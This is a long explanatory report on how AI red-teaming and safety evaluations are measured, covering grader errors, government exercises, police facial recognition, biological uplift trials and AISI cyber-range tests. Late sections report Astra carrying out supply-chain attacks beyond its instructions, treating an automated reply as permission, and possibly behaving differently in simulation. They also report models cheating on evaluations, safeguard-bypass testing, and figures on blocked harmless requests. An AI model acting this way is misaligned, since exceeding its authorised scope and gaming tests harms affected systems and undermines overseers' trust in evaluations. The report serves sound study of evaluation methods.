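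If the testers knew the grader's error rates exactly, they could correct the total without reading any outputs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the expected result as the catch rate multiplied by the true failure rate, plus the false-alarm rate multiplied by the share of harmless outputs. Working backwards from 5.85% gives the true failure rate of 1%. But if the depot believed that its grader wrongly flagged 4% of harmless orders when the real figure was 5%, it would calculate a failure rate of 2.2%. The grader's error rates can also differ between systems. In an example from the paper, a grader is 80% accurate on the outputs of two equally vulnerable systems, yet reports an average success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

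False alarms are even more damaging when testers allow many tries and stop at the first flagged output. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless orders at random, an assistant that never makes a false order still has a 99% chance of at least one flag in 100 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, for one small model, the attack that relied on mass repetition looked the most successful of those tested, but fell to last place once the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each kind of request instead of stopping at one.

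*A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that automated graders performed only slightly better than chance on the outputs of attacked models. People labelled only outputs that another grader had flagged, so the sample left out the many plain refusals that any grader can recognise. In the study by Wan and colleagues, which included those easy cases, all eight graders agreed on 928 of 1,040 answers. The two results are compatible if graders do well on obvious cases and badly on the doubtful ones that determine the attack success rate. Adding more graders does not reliably fix this, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which graders agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

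Automated grading can be more accurate when a failure is a definite action. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for groups of AI agents, checked its automated grader against 140 logs that people had labelled. On a measure that counts both missed failures and false alarms, the grader scored 100% for prompt injection and 75% for agents that contradicted each other. In the depot's tests, an ordinary program can compare the part, quantity, supplier and price in a draft with the correct order, which the testers know because they invented the document. Only the one-sentence reason needs a language model or a person to judge it.

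### Checking what the grader flagged and what it missed

Somebody still has to read the 585 flagged drafts. At two minutes each, that would take about 20 hours, which is reasonable for a system that orders military parts. The reader removes the 495 false alarms and learns how the 90 real attacks worked, which the engineers need to know to fix the assistant.

Human judgement also has problems. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that most practitioners still trusted people more than automated graders, but that the field lacked standards for choosing human graders. Some teams used online workers, and others used students or colleagues. The person who labelled answers for Wan and colleagues could check whether computer code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Labellers may also follow different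 rules. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would fail, whereas Wan and colleagues required fake news to be plausible enough to do harm. The depot's logistics specialist should settle doubtful cases, and a second reader should independently label some of the same drafts to show how often the two disagree.

Reading the flagged drafts reduces the count from 585 to 90, but the true number is 100. The other ten are among the 9,415 drafts that the grader passed. They may be the most dangerous, since an attack that fools the grader may also fool the approver. *A Coin Flip for Safety* could not measure such misses because nobody labelled the outputs its first grader had passed. Wan and colleagues labelled everything, so they were able to measure them.

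The depot cannot easily read all 9,415 drafts, so it takes a random sample. A sample of 500 has a 58% chance of containing none of the ten. Finding none would still leave an upper bound of 0.6%, or about 56 missed failures. A sample of 3,000 would reduce the chance of finding none to about 2%, but would take roughly 100 hours to read. The testers can learn more in fewer hours by sampling more heavily from drafts that the grader nearly flagged, as long as they allow for this when they calculate the total.

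They can also test the grader directly by mixing 200 known false orders into the drafts and counting how many it flags. If it flags 180, that is some evidence for a catch rate of 90%. But testers can plant only the kinds of failure they know how to make, so the depot still has someone read a random sample of the drafts the grader passed.

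## What have published government and defence exercises found?

Few government exercises have published results, and most of those results are not detailed enough to show how often a system fails. The results of a Pentagon exercise on medical chatbots give the number of findings but say almost nothing about them. The fullest figures come from tests of British police facial recognition, which measure ordinary errors without anyone trying to defeat the system. The Ministry of Defence has a platform for comparing suppliers' models, but no scores from it appear to be public.

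### Chatbots in military medicine

In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts look for faults in three popular large language models. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. Participants came from the armed services, their medical university and the Defense Health Agency. They tested two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, and produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to the Defense Health Agency.

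Much of what is known about the pilot's design comes from DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*. The participants were volunteers who invented cases instead of using real patients' records. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias. The Pentagon still gave that reason for refusing to name the models after the exercise, when the names could no longer influence testing. It disclosed only that some of the biases related to demographics and could affect the military's healthcare system.

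Using clinicians was a good choice because a doctor can notice when a fluent summary leaves out an allergy, an omission a security tester would probably miss.

The 800 findings work out at about four per participant, but a failure rate cannot be calculated because the Pentagon has not disclosed how many attempts the participants made. If each person had ten exchanges with the models, the rate would be 40% (800 findings from 2,000 exchanges). With 100 exchanges each, it would be 4% (800 from 20,000). The count would probably have been higher with 400 participants, even if the models were the same. Several people may have reported the same fault, and a simple count gives a clumsy sentence the same weight as a dangerous dose. The total also combines three models and two uses, so one model could have produced most of the findings while another did well.

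News coverage made the number sound more certain than it was. Perez's report for the trade publication MeriTalk opens with the "identification of more than 800 vulnerabilities", but the official statement it quotes refers to "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

When the Pentagon announced the results in January 2025, it promised to turn them into benchmark datasets for judging future vendors and tools. It was also writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises. It is unclear whether the datasets or the playbook appeared, or whether the programme continued. The Pentagon would have good reason to withhold the datasets from vendors, but that reason doesn't apply to the number of attempts.

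*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes three other exercises that Humane Intelligence helped to run in late 2024. In the first, part of a NIST pilot, 457 US residents enrolled to attack three models by seeking harmful food advice from a meal planner, nonsensical itineraries from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise on office software with an undisclosed US government partner. The third exercise, with a Singaporean government agency, looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. The paper, co-written by several Humane Intelligence staff, argues that such exercises deliver meaningful results, but it gives no success rates for any of the three.

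### How a threshold changes police facial recognition

The public record on police facial recognition is much better. Testers run photographs of known people through the software and count the mistakes in a known number of searches, which gives an error rate. These tests aren't red teaming, because nobody tries to fool the software.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the facial recognition software used with the Police National Database, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. Police submit a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from CCTV, and the software compares it with custody photographs. The Home Office, which provides the system, commissioned the test. The laboratory searched a database of about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, using pictures of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets.

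When the software always had to return its best match, it picked the right person in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But this setup always returns somebody, so a search for a person who isn't in the database will always produce the wrong person. Police can avoid this by setting a match threshold, the similarity score a photograph must reach before the software returns it. In the table, a false match means the software returned at least one photograph when the person was not in the database.

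| Match threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | False matches, white women | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 finds about eight more people in every hundred, but raises the false match rate from zero to almost a third. The disparity between Black and white women depends on the threshold and on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. At 0.80, the false match rate for Black women is about 100 times the rate for white women, but that ratio is unreliable because the white women's rate of 0.1% represents about one false match in roughly 800 searches. At 0.70, the ratio falls to about five, but the difference grows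 from 10 percentage points to 57. Comparing only the ratios would therefore make the lower threshold look fairer.

A strict threshold shifts the disparity from false matches to missed matches. At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found 98% of the Asian people it should have found, compared with 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

False matches mainly harm people already in the database, who may become suspects because they resemble the person in the picture. People wrongly matched usually belong to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the laboratory adjusted its results to reflect who the police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the people wrongly returned as the best match, although they account for about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. White men account for 69% of those arrests and would make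 up 29% of the wrong matches.

Results on real cases could be worse because the test pictures were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike much CCTV footage. The Police National Database also holds about 19 million searchable images, roughly 100 times as many as the test database, and a larger database has more lookalikes. Computer Weekly reported that in the laboratory's 2023 test of a different product, from the Japanese firm NEC, the false match rate at one setting rose from one in 60,000 with 1,000 images on the watchlist to one in 6,000 with 10,000.

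### What the police did with the results

The Home Office published the Cognitec report in December 2025 with a short explanation, its *Summary* (2025). The *Summary* states that, at the setting police use, which it doesn't specify, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. It adds that the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In the laboratory's results, the software found the right person in 99% or more of searches only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where at least one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database produced a false match. If the Home Office took its figure from this test, the false matches were not confined to a very limited set of circumstances.

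Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year, since September 2024, according to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey for *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, but reversed the decision the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office and the council refused to disclose which threshold police now use. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO about the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

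The fall from 56% to 14% could mean that most of the lost matches were false and the higher threshold was saving officers' time, or that real CCTV images are so poor that even correct matches score badly and police were missing suspects they should have found. The laboratory's results can't show which explanation is right, because its images were too good. To find out, forces would have to record how many matches turned out to be correct, but a 2026 inspection found that they often lacked the information to judge what the searches contributed to investigations.

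The Home Office asked for that inspection as part of its response. It also bought a replacement algorithm, and the police reissued their training and guidance. In the meantime, the Home Office's main assurance was that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match. The laboratory had not tested this safeguard because it expressly excluded the effect of human checks from its evaluation.

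The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, found the human checks uneven. It reports in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a potential match through other enquiries. It made 16 recommendations and called for more work to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. About a third either thought a match counts as evidence of identity, which it does not, or were unsure. The survey reached only 13% of eligible users, who may not be typical. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to documents that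 Wilding and Boffey obtained.

### The replacement algorithm and the dispute in Essex

The laboratory tested a version of the software that was already old. Cognitec told Biometric Update that several upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. This is the vendor's own claim, but it suggests a weakness in how the system was maintained as well as in the product.

The replacement comes from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same pictures and found a range of thresholds, from 3,052 to 3,981 on Idemia's scale, at which the algorithm made no mistakes. Disparities reappeared outside that range. At a much stricter setting, for example, the algorithm identified 95% of Black men but 90% of Black women.

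A perfect score is good news, but it also suggests the test was too easy to reveal where the algorithm fails. The sample included only 60 Black women. If each counts as one observation, finding no false matches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, by the calculation described earlier for tests with no failures. The pictures were also no closer to CCTV quality than before. In its *Summary* (2025) of this second test, the Home Office commits to choosing the settings using evidence from the laboratory and other sources, and to monitoring the results. It leaves later changes to the police, who lowered the threshold last time. The new algorithm was due for operational testing in early 2026, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch interprets the inspection as showing that forces still use the old one.

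Two studies of Essex Police's facial recognition software disagreed about whether differences in how well it identified different groups were statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance. The force scans crowds with live cameras and Corsight's Apollo 4 software. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found the software was better at identifying Black men on the watchlist than people in any other group, and that the difference was significant. The force paused its deployments. Three months later it received a study from the National Physical Laboratory, which also found a difference but did not consider it significant. Neither study found that false alerts fell disproportionately on any group.

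Essex chose a threshold of 55 after taking advice from Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He advised against going higher because the cameras would miss more wanted people. Lowering the threshold to 51 would identify 1.7% more of them but raise the proportion of false alarms by 0.23%, which he thought was not necessarily worth it. The published accounts differ on which thresholds the laboratory found fair. Both list 55, but Essex also lists 60 and 65, while Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* also lists 63.

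The disagreement between the studies matters because of how the laboratory defines fairness. It considers a system equitable if groups do not differ, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if the difference has no real consequence for the people affected. Under the second condition, a small test is more likely to find a system equitable, because with fewer people a real difference is harder to distinguish from chance. In the Cognitec test at a threshold of 0.90, the software found 90% of Black women and 83% of Black men. This seven-point gap narrowly missed statistical significance, so the laboratory did not include it among its key findings. A client testing a system for fairness should decide beforehand how large a gap it would accept, then pay for a test large enough to detect a gap of that size.

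### The AI Model Arena

In November 2025 the Ministry of Defence launched the AI Model Arena, a platform where suppliers compete by submitting their models for testing. The Defence AI Centre developed it with the testing firm Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund. It can assess up to 100 models at once and scores them on performance, reliability, robustness and security.

The only detailed description of the method comes from Advai, the firm that runs it. In *The AI Model Arena*, an article on Advai's site, Fawcett (2025) writes that suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface and every model undergoes the same tests. Advai designs the tests with the customer for a particular task, such as detecting objects in images. The article defines reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as the same in unusual conditions, and security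 as the same under attack. The results appear on a secure dashboard with leaderboards.

Fawcett claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money, but he gives no supporting figures. He also argues that the Arena is not benchmarking, since its tests simulate changing conditions in a realistic mission. Such simulation would make it a better benchmark, but giving every model the same tests is still benchmarking. Adapting attacks to each of 100 models instead would be slow.

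The Defence AI Centre aimed to have the platform live by March 2026, and it was in use by September. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invites suppliers to compete to provide image recognition for swarms of autonomous drones operating over land. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, the new body exempt from some standard controls, sponsors the competition. In the first stage, from 16 September to 11 October 2026, the ministry tests submitted models on a military object-detection task. Suppliers who reach the second stage spend about two weeks working with military users on more representative data, and a third stage follows in early 2027.

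Suppliers will receive feedback on how their models performed, but the notice does not mention publishing any scores. It also leaves the details of the evaluation method to a supplier briefing, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the score will depend on resisting attack, which matters because an enemy will try to deceive the drone. The Arena grew out of an earlier project in which the Royal Navy tested several suppliers' models side by side. Neither the Defence AI Centre nor Fawcett gives results from that project.

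### Advai's government-funded research

Advai has done other defence work for DASA, the government's defence innovation fund, which began paying the firm in 2020 to develop ways of attacking and defending systems that interpret images or text. This work included the printed patterns described earlier and, later, a system that DASA says retrains AI models automatically in the field, again without giving any measurements.

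Advai describes two further projects on its own website. The National Cyber Security Centre sponsored and oversaw one, in which the firm examined the weaknesses of five advanced object detectors. In the other, Advai showed Ministry of Defence staff a live video in which software drew a box around a person's face. Advai then ran a small piece of code that made the box disappear. The firm also demonstrated its technology to the defence secretary and the chancellor in March 2025.

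These demonstrations probably happened much as Advai describes them, and academic researchers have long known that image recognition can be fooled. But the demonstrator chooses the software, the camera and the moment. A general who watches learns that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work against the system his own troops use, or whether an enemy without access to the video feed could do it.

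### What remains unpublished

None of these exercises gives an attack success rate for an AI system in military service. The public also cannot see which products failed a test and lost a contract, or whether a weakness returned after engineers fixed it. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since an enemy could use information such as which patterns hide a vehicle from a British drone. Suppliers also have commercial reasons to hide poor scores from competitors.

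The published results are not a representative sample. Testing firms publicise attacks that worked because these help to sell testing. Government departments have an incentive to announce a problem together with its solution. When the Home Office published the bias in its facial recognition software, it had already bought a replacement. Published results may therefore make military AI seem easier to fool than it is, and departments seem quicker to fix problems than they are. There is too little public evidence to show how accurate either impression is.

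Departments could publish more without helping an enemy. For each medical use, the Pentagon could have given the number of attempts and the number and severity of distinct faults without naming a model or describing any prompts.

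## How are chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers tested?

Testers of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers ask whether a model helps someone do serious damage that they could not have managed with a search engine and a textbook. The army depot's testers looked for ways to make an assistant fail its owner, but here a model can harm other people by doing exactly what its user asks. Testers also have to limit what they write down, because a full record of the most worrying answers would help an attacker.

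Biology and cyber account for most of the published results. Much nuclear weapons knowledge is classified, so developers need government help to test for it, as Anthropic has had from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Chemical dangers get less attention than biological ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with its flagship model, says the company prioritises biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. OpenAI then uses those tests as indicators for a combined "biological and chemical" rating, so the rating is only weak evidence about chemical weapons.

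### Knowledge, uplift and safeguards

Testers measure a model's knowledge by asking it difficult questions. They measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, by giving people a task and letting only some of them use the model. They test safeguards by requesting forbidden help and counting how often the model refuses or its filters block the request.

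SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has a test of 322 questions about problems in virology laboratories. The 36 virologists who took it averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% when OpenAI ran the test. Astra evidently knows a lot about problems that an expert can write down as a question, but the score doesn't show whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory, or whether Astra would share it with someone who meant harm.

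Models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they refuse dangerous requests. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored almost the same on another SecureBio test, about human pathogens (65.9% and 66.5%). But when OpenAI tried a fixed set of prompts designed to extract high-risk biological help, Astra refused 97.3% of them and Sol refused 5.8%. That gap exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI's attacking models had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. OpenAI also ran this test without the filters that protect its products. On a separate set of requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% and Sol 66.2%. Astra also blocked more harmless requests, about one in 20 compared with one in 100 for Sol.

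Refusals can distort knowledge scores too. OpenAI has an unpublished set of 60 multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print. Astra's reported scores are equivalent to 38 right answers, 16 refusals or partial answers, and 6 wrong answers. The score is 63% if the 16 count as wrong, 86% if they are left out, and 90% if they count as right. OpenAI's warning level for this test is 80%, so whether Astra exceeds it depends on how those 16 are counted. OpenAI counts refusals as right to get a cautious upper limit, whereas SecureBio leaves them out, so the two organisations' figures aren't directly comparable. For the most sensitive subjects, OpenAI avoids the problem by testing a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse.

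### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in the Boston area. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

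The participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the "core sequence", which stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

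Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

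Other results suggest a modest benefit. With models, 68.8% of participants grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference, but this comparison excludes people who dropped out, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them.

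After the trial, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped, but they may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

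The participants' behaviour suggests why strong test scores did not lead to strong results. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had little way of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. Of the participants who had models, 40% never uploaded a photograph to them. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so using the models more may not be enough to improve results.

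### What the trial can show about later models

The newest models in the trial were GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1, which they could use for the last few days. Later models have more knowledge, make different mistakes and can work through long tasks as agents. People have also become more used to asking models for help. The 2.62 upper limit therefore applies only to the novices and models in the trial, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

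The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain a laboratory and materials, as a real attacker would have to, because the researchers supplied them. Nor did participants join the steps into a single process. But the trial tested only novices, and a trained biologist might get much more from the same models because she could recognise a bad answer and ask a better question. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so those filters did not cause the low success rate, but the models may still have refused some requests because of their training.

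Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group would succeed, about five times the actual figure. Predictions of what novices could do with Astra, if based on its virology score, may also be too high, but only a new trial would show whether they are.

The British government described AISI's findings more confidently. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in December 2025, describes AI systems as helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of reach. Hong and colleagues list AISI's report among earlier laboratory studies that they call small, short or both. The two results can both be true, because a model may help a novice finish one procedure without helping many novices complete a long series of them.

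### When a developer declares a biological danger

Developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process by itself.

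OpenAI rated Astra High because Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four question sets when refusals were counted as correct answers. The company is considering retiring two of those three sets because they may no longer distinguish between models. It calls the rating precautionary and accepts that laboratory uplift studies could change it. The rating means that OpenAI could not rule out uplift, but no trial has shown that Astra gives novices any.

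For the Critical threshold, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction. Astra fell short on all four, though OpenAI admits that the pass marks were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In separate tests by SecureBio, however, Astra achieved the highest virology scores SecureBio had recorded, and a helpful-only version narrowly set a new high on a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers use. SecureBio's reviewers doubted whether the best answer would work in practice. These tests gave OpenAI an outside check on the model's abilities, but OpenAI itself decided what those abilities meant.

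### Attacks on simulated networks

Cyber tests are easier to run safely because a model can attack a copy of a network, which AISI calls a cyber range, instead of a real one. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and performance was still improving at that limit.

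AISI had to build harder ranges within months. "Zero Energy", its hardest so far, imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier range, it has strong security controls and no weakness planted as a way in. AISI published the results on December 1, 2026.

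| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial site | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

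The May figures come from *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), and the Zero Energy counts come from *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%. The difference between Sol and the two Astra models is much too large to be chance.

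GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received a goal but no directions, and built or repaired their own tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and, unlike in its July evaluation, gave them no internet access. A network error also let both Astra models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to put behind further barriers, though the models still had no passwords. The result therefore shows what they can do once they are partly inside a network. AISI plans to test both this starting position and the intended one in the next version of the test. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka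 modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections.

Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network. But it attacked the same network in all 12 runs, so the results are much weaker evidence of how it would do against others.

### What a simulated range leaves out

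Nobody was defending these networks. On The Last Ones, a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate an alert and remove the intruder. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates issued since September.

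The absence of defenders matters because these models may have improved least at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the cyber-evaluation firm Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded in 100% of its attempts at simulated network attacks but only 52% of its attempts at evasion, compared with 51% for Sol. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, telling organisations that the Zero Energy result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team.

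The range was probably harder to attack than a real target in some ways, because it had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live business networks. AISI believes the models' true abilities exceed what it measured, and notes that a bigger budget or a human partner could improve the results. It did not test models working with a human partner, so even the most impressive cyber figures cover only what a model can do alone and don't measure how much it would help a criminal who already has some skill.

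Models also sometimes cheat. CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up solutions online, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Old test results are also hard to rely on because models are improving so quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend, though according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The NCSC now regards cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, so ministries and armed forces need to reassess their own defences.

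### Attacks that nobody asked for

All of these tests cover cases where a person has told the model to attack. In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether Astra would attack targets that its instructions did not cover. AISI ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulation, with the cyber classifiers off, and looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people use.

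Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated the automated reply, which told it to use its best judgement, as approval.

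OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion about the same model. It reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope and was flagged about half as many times for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings may be right. OpenAI's simulation used mostly ordinary work, while AISI drew on previous incidents to create situations in which a model might misbehave. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so if two models attempt attacks equally often, the more skilful one would score worse.

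The main weakness of AISI's test is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI concludes only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

### How far outsiders checked the Critical cyber rating

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal.

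The most important evidence came from OpenAI's own staff, who gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, supervised it for safety, and offered no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release, and under 12 hours to take control of the operating system. OpenAI has not named either product, because people may still be running versions with the flaws.

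Irregular's outside tests also showed that Astra was a large advance. It solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold defined by hardened targets. The two sets of tests may have used different targets or different definitions of "hardened", but outsiders can't check because the product names were withheld.

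Zero Energy gave independent support for the second part of the definition, with the reservations about its starting position, three months after OpenAI made its decision. Rating Astra too high would have been the safer mistake, because the Critical level requires OpenAI to add safeguards. An outside check is more valuable when a developer decides that a model has stayed below a threshold.

Four private firms also tried to defeat the safeguards, with more information than an ordinary user would have about which requests the filters blocked. OpenAI reports that none found a method that met its criteria, which required the attack to unlock forbidden help without making the model much less capable. OpenAI does not name the firms or say how many attempts they made, so its account does not show whether they included Faculty, which has advertised safeguard testing with OpenAI. OpenAI's own searches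 found new methods, which it says it has addressed. AISI had found a way around every system it tested up to late 2025, although the time its experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

### Handling dangerous test material

The simplest protection is to test something harmless that requires similar skills. Hong and colleagues used a virus that does not cause disease and chose unconnected tasks so that nobody could follow them as a recipe. For one of its Critical tests, OpenAI asked models to predict the evolution of viruses that infect only bacteria. For another, it used results from academics' earlier experiments with viruses that cannot reproduce.

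Using stand-ins makes the meaning of a score uncertain. A model might predict the behaviour of a harmless virus well and a dangerous one badly, or the reverse. Stand-ins can also have ordinary defects. OpenAI retired one test after some versions of the model used a label left in the software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

Testers keep many question sets unpublished, which stops models from learning the answers in training and keeps the material from attackers. OpenAI shares its detailed attack scenarios only with selected outside organisations. Writing the questions takes specialist knowledge, so a tester cannot simply hire online workers. Virologists with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote and reviewed SecureBio's questions. Government work may also require security clearance.

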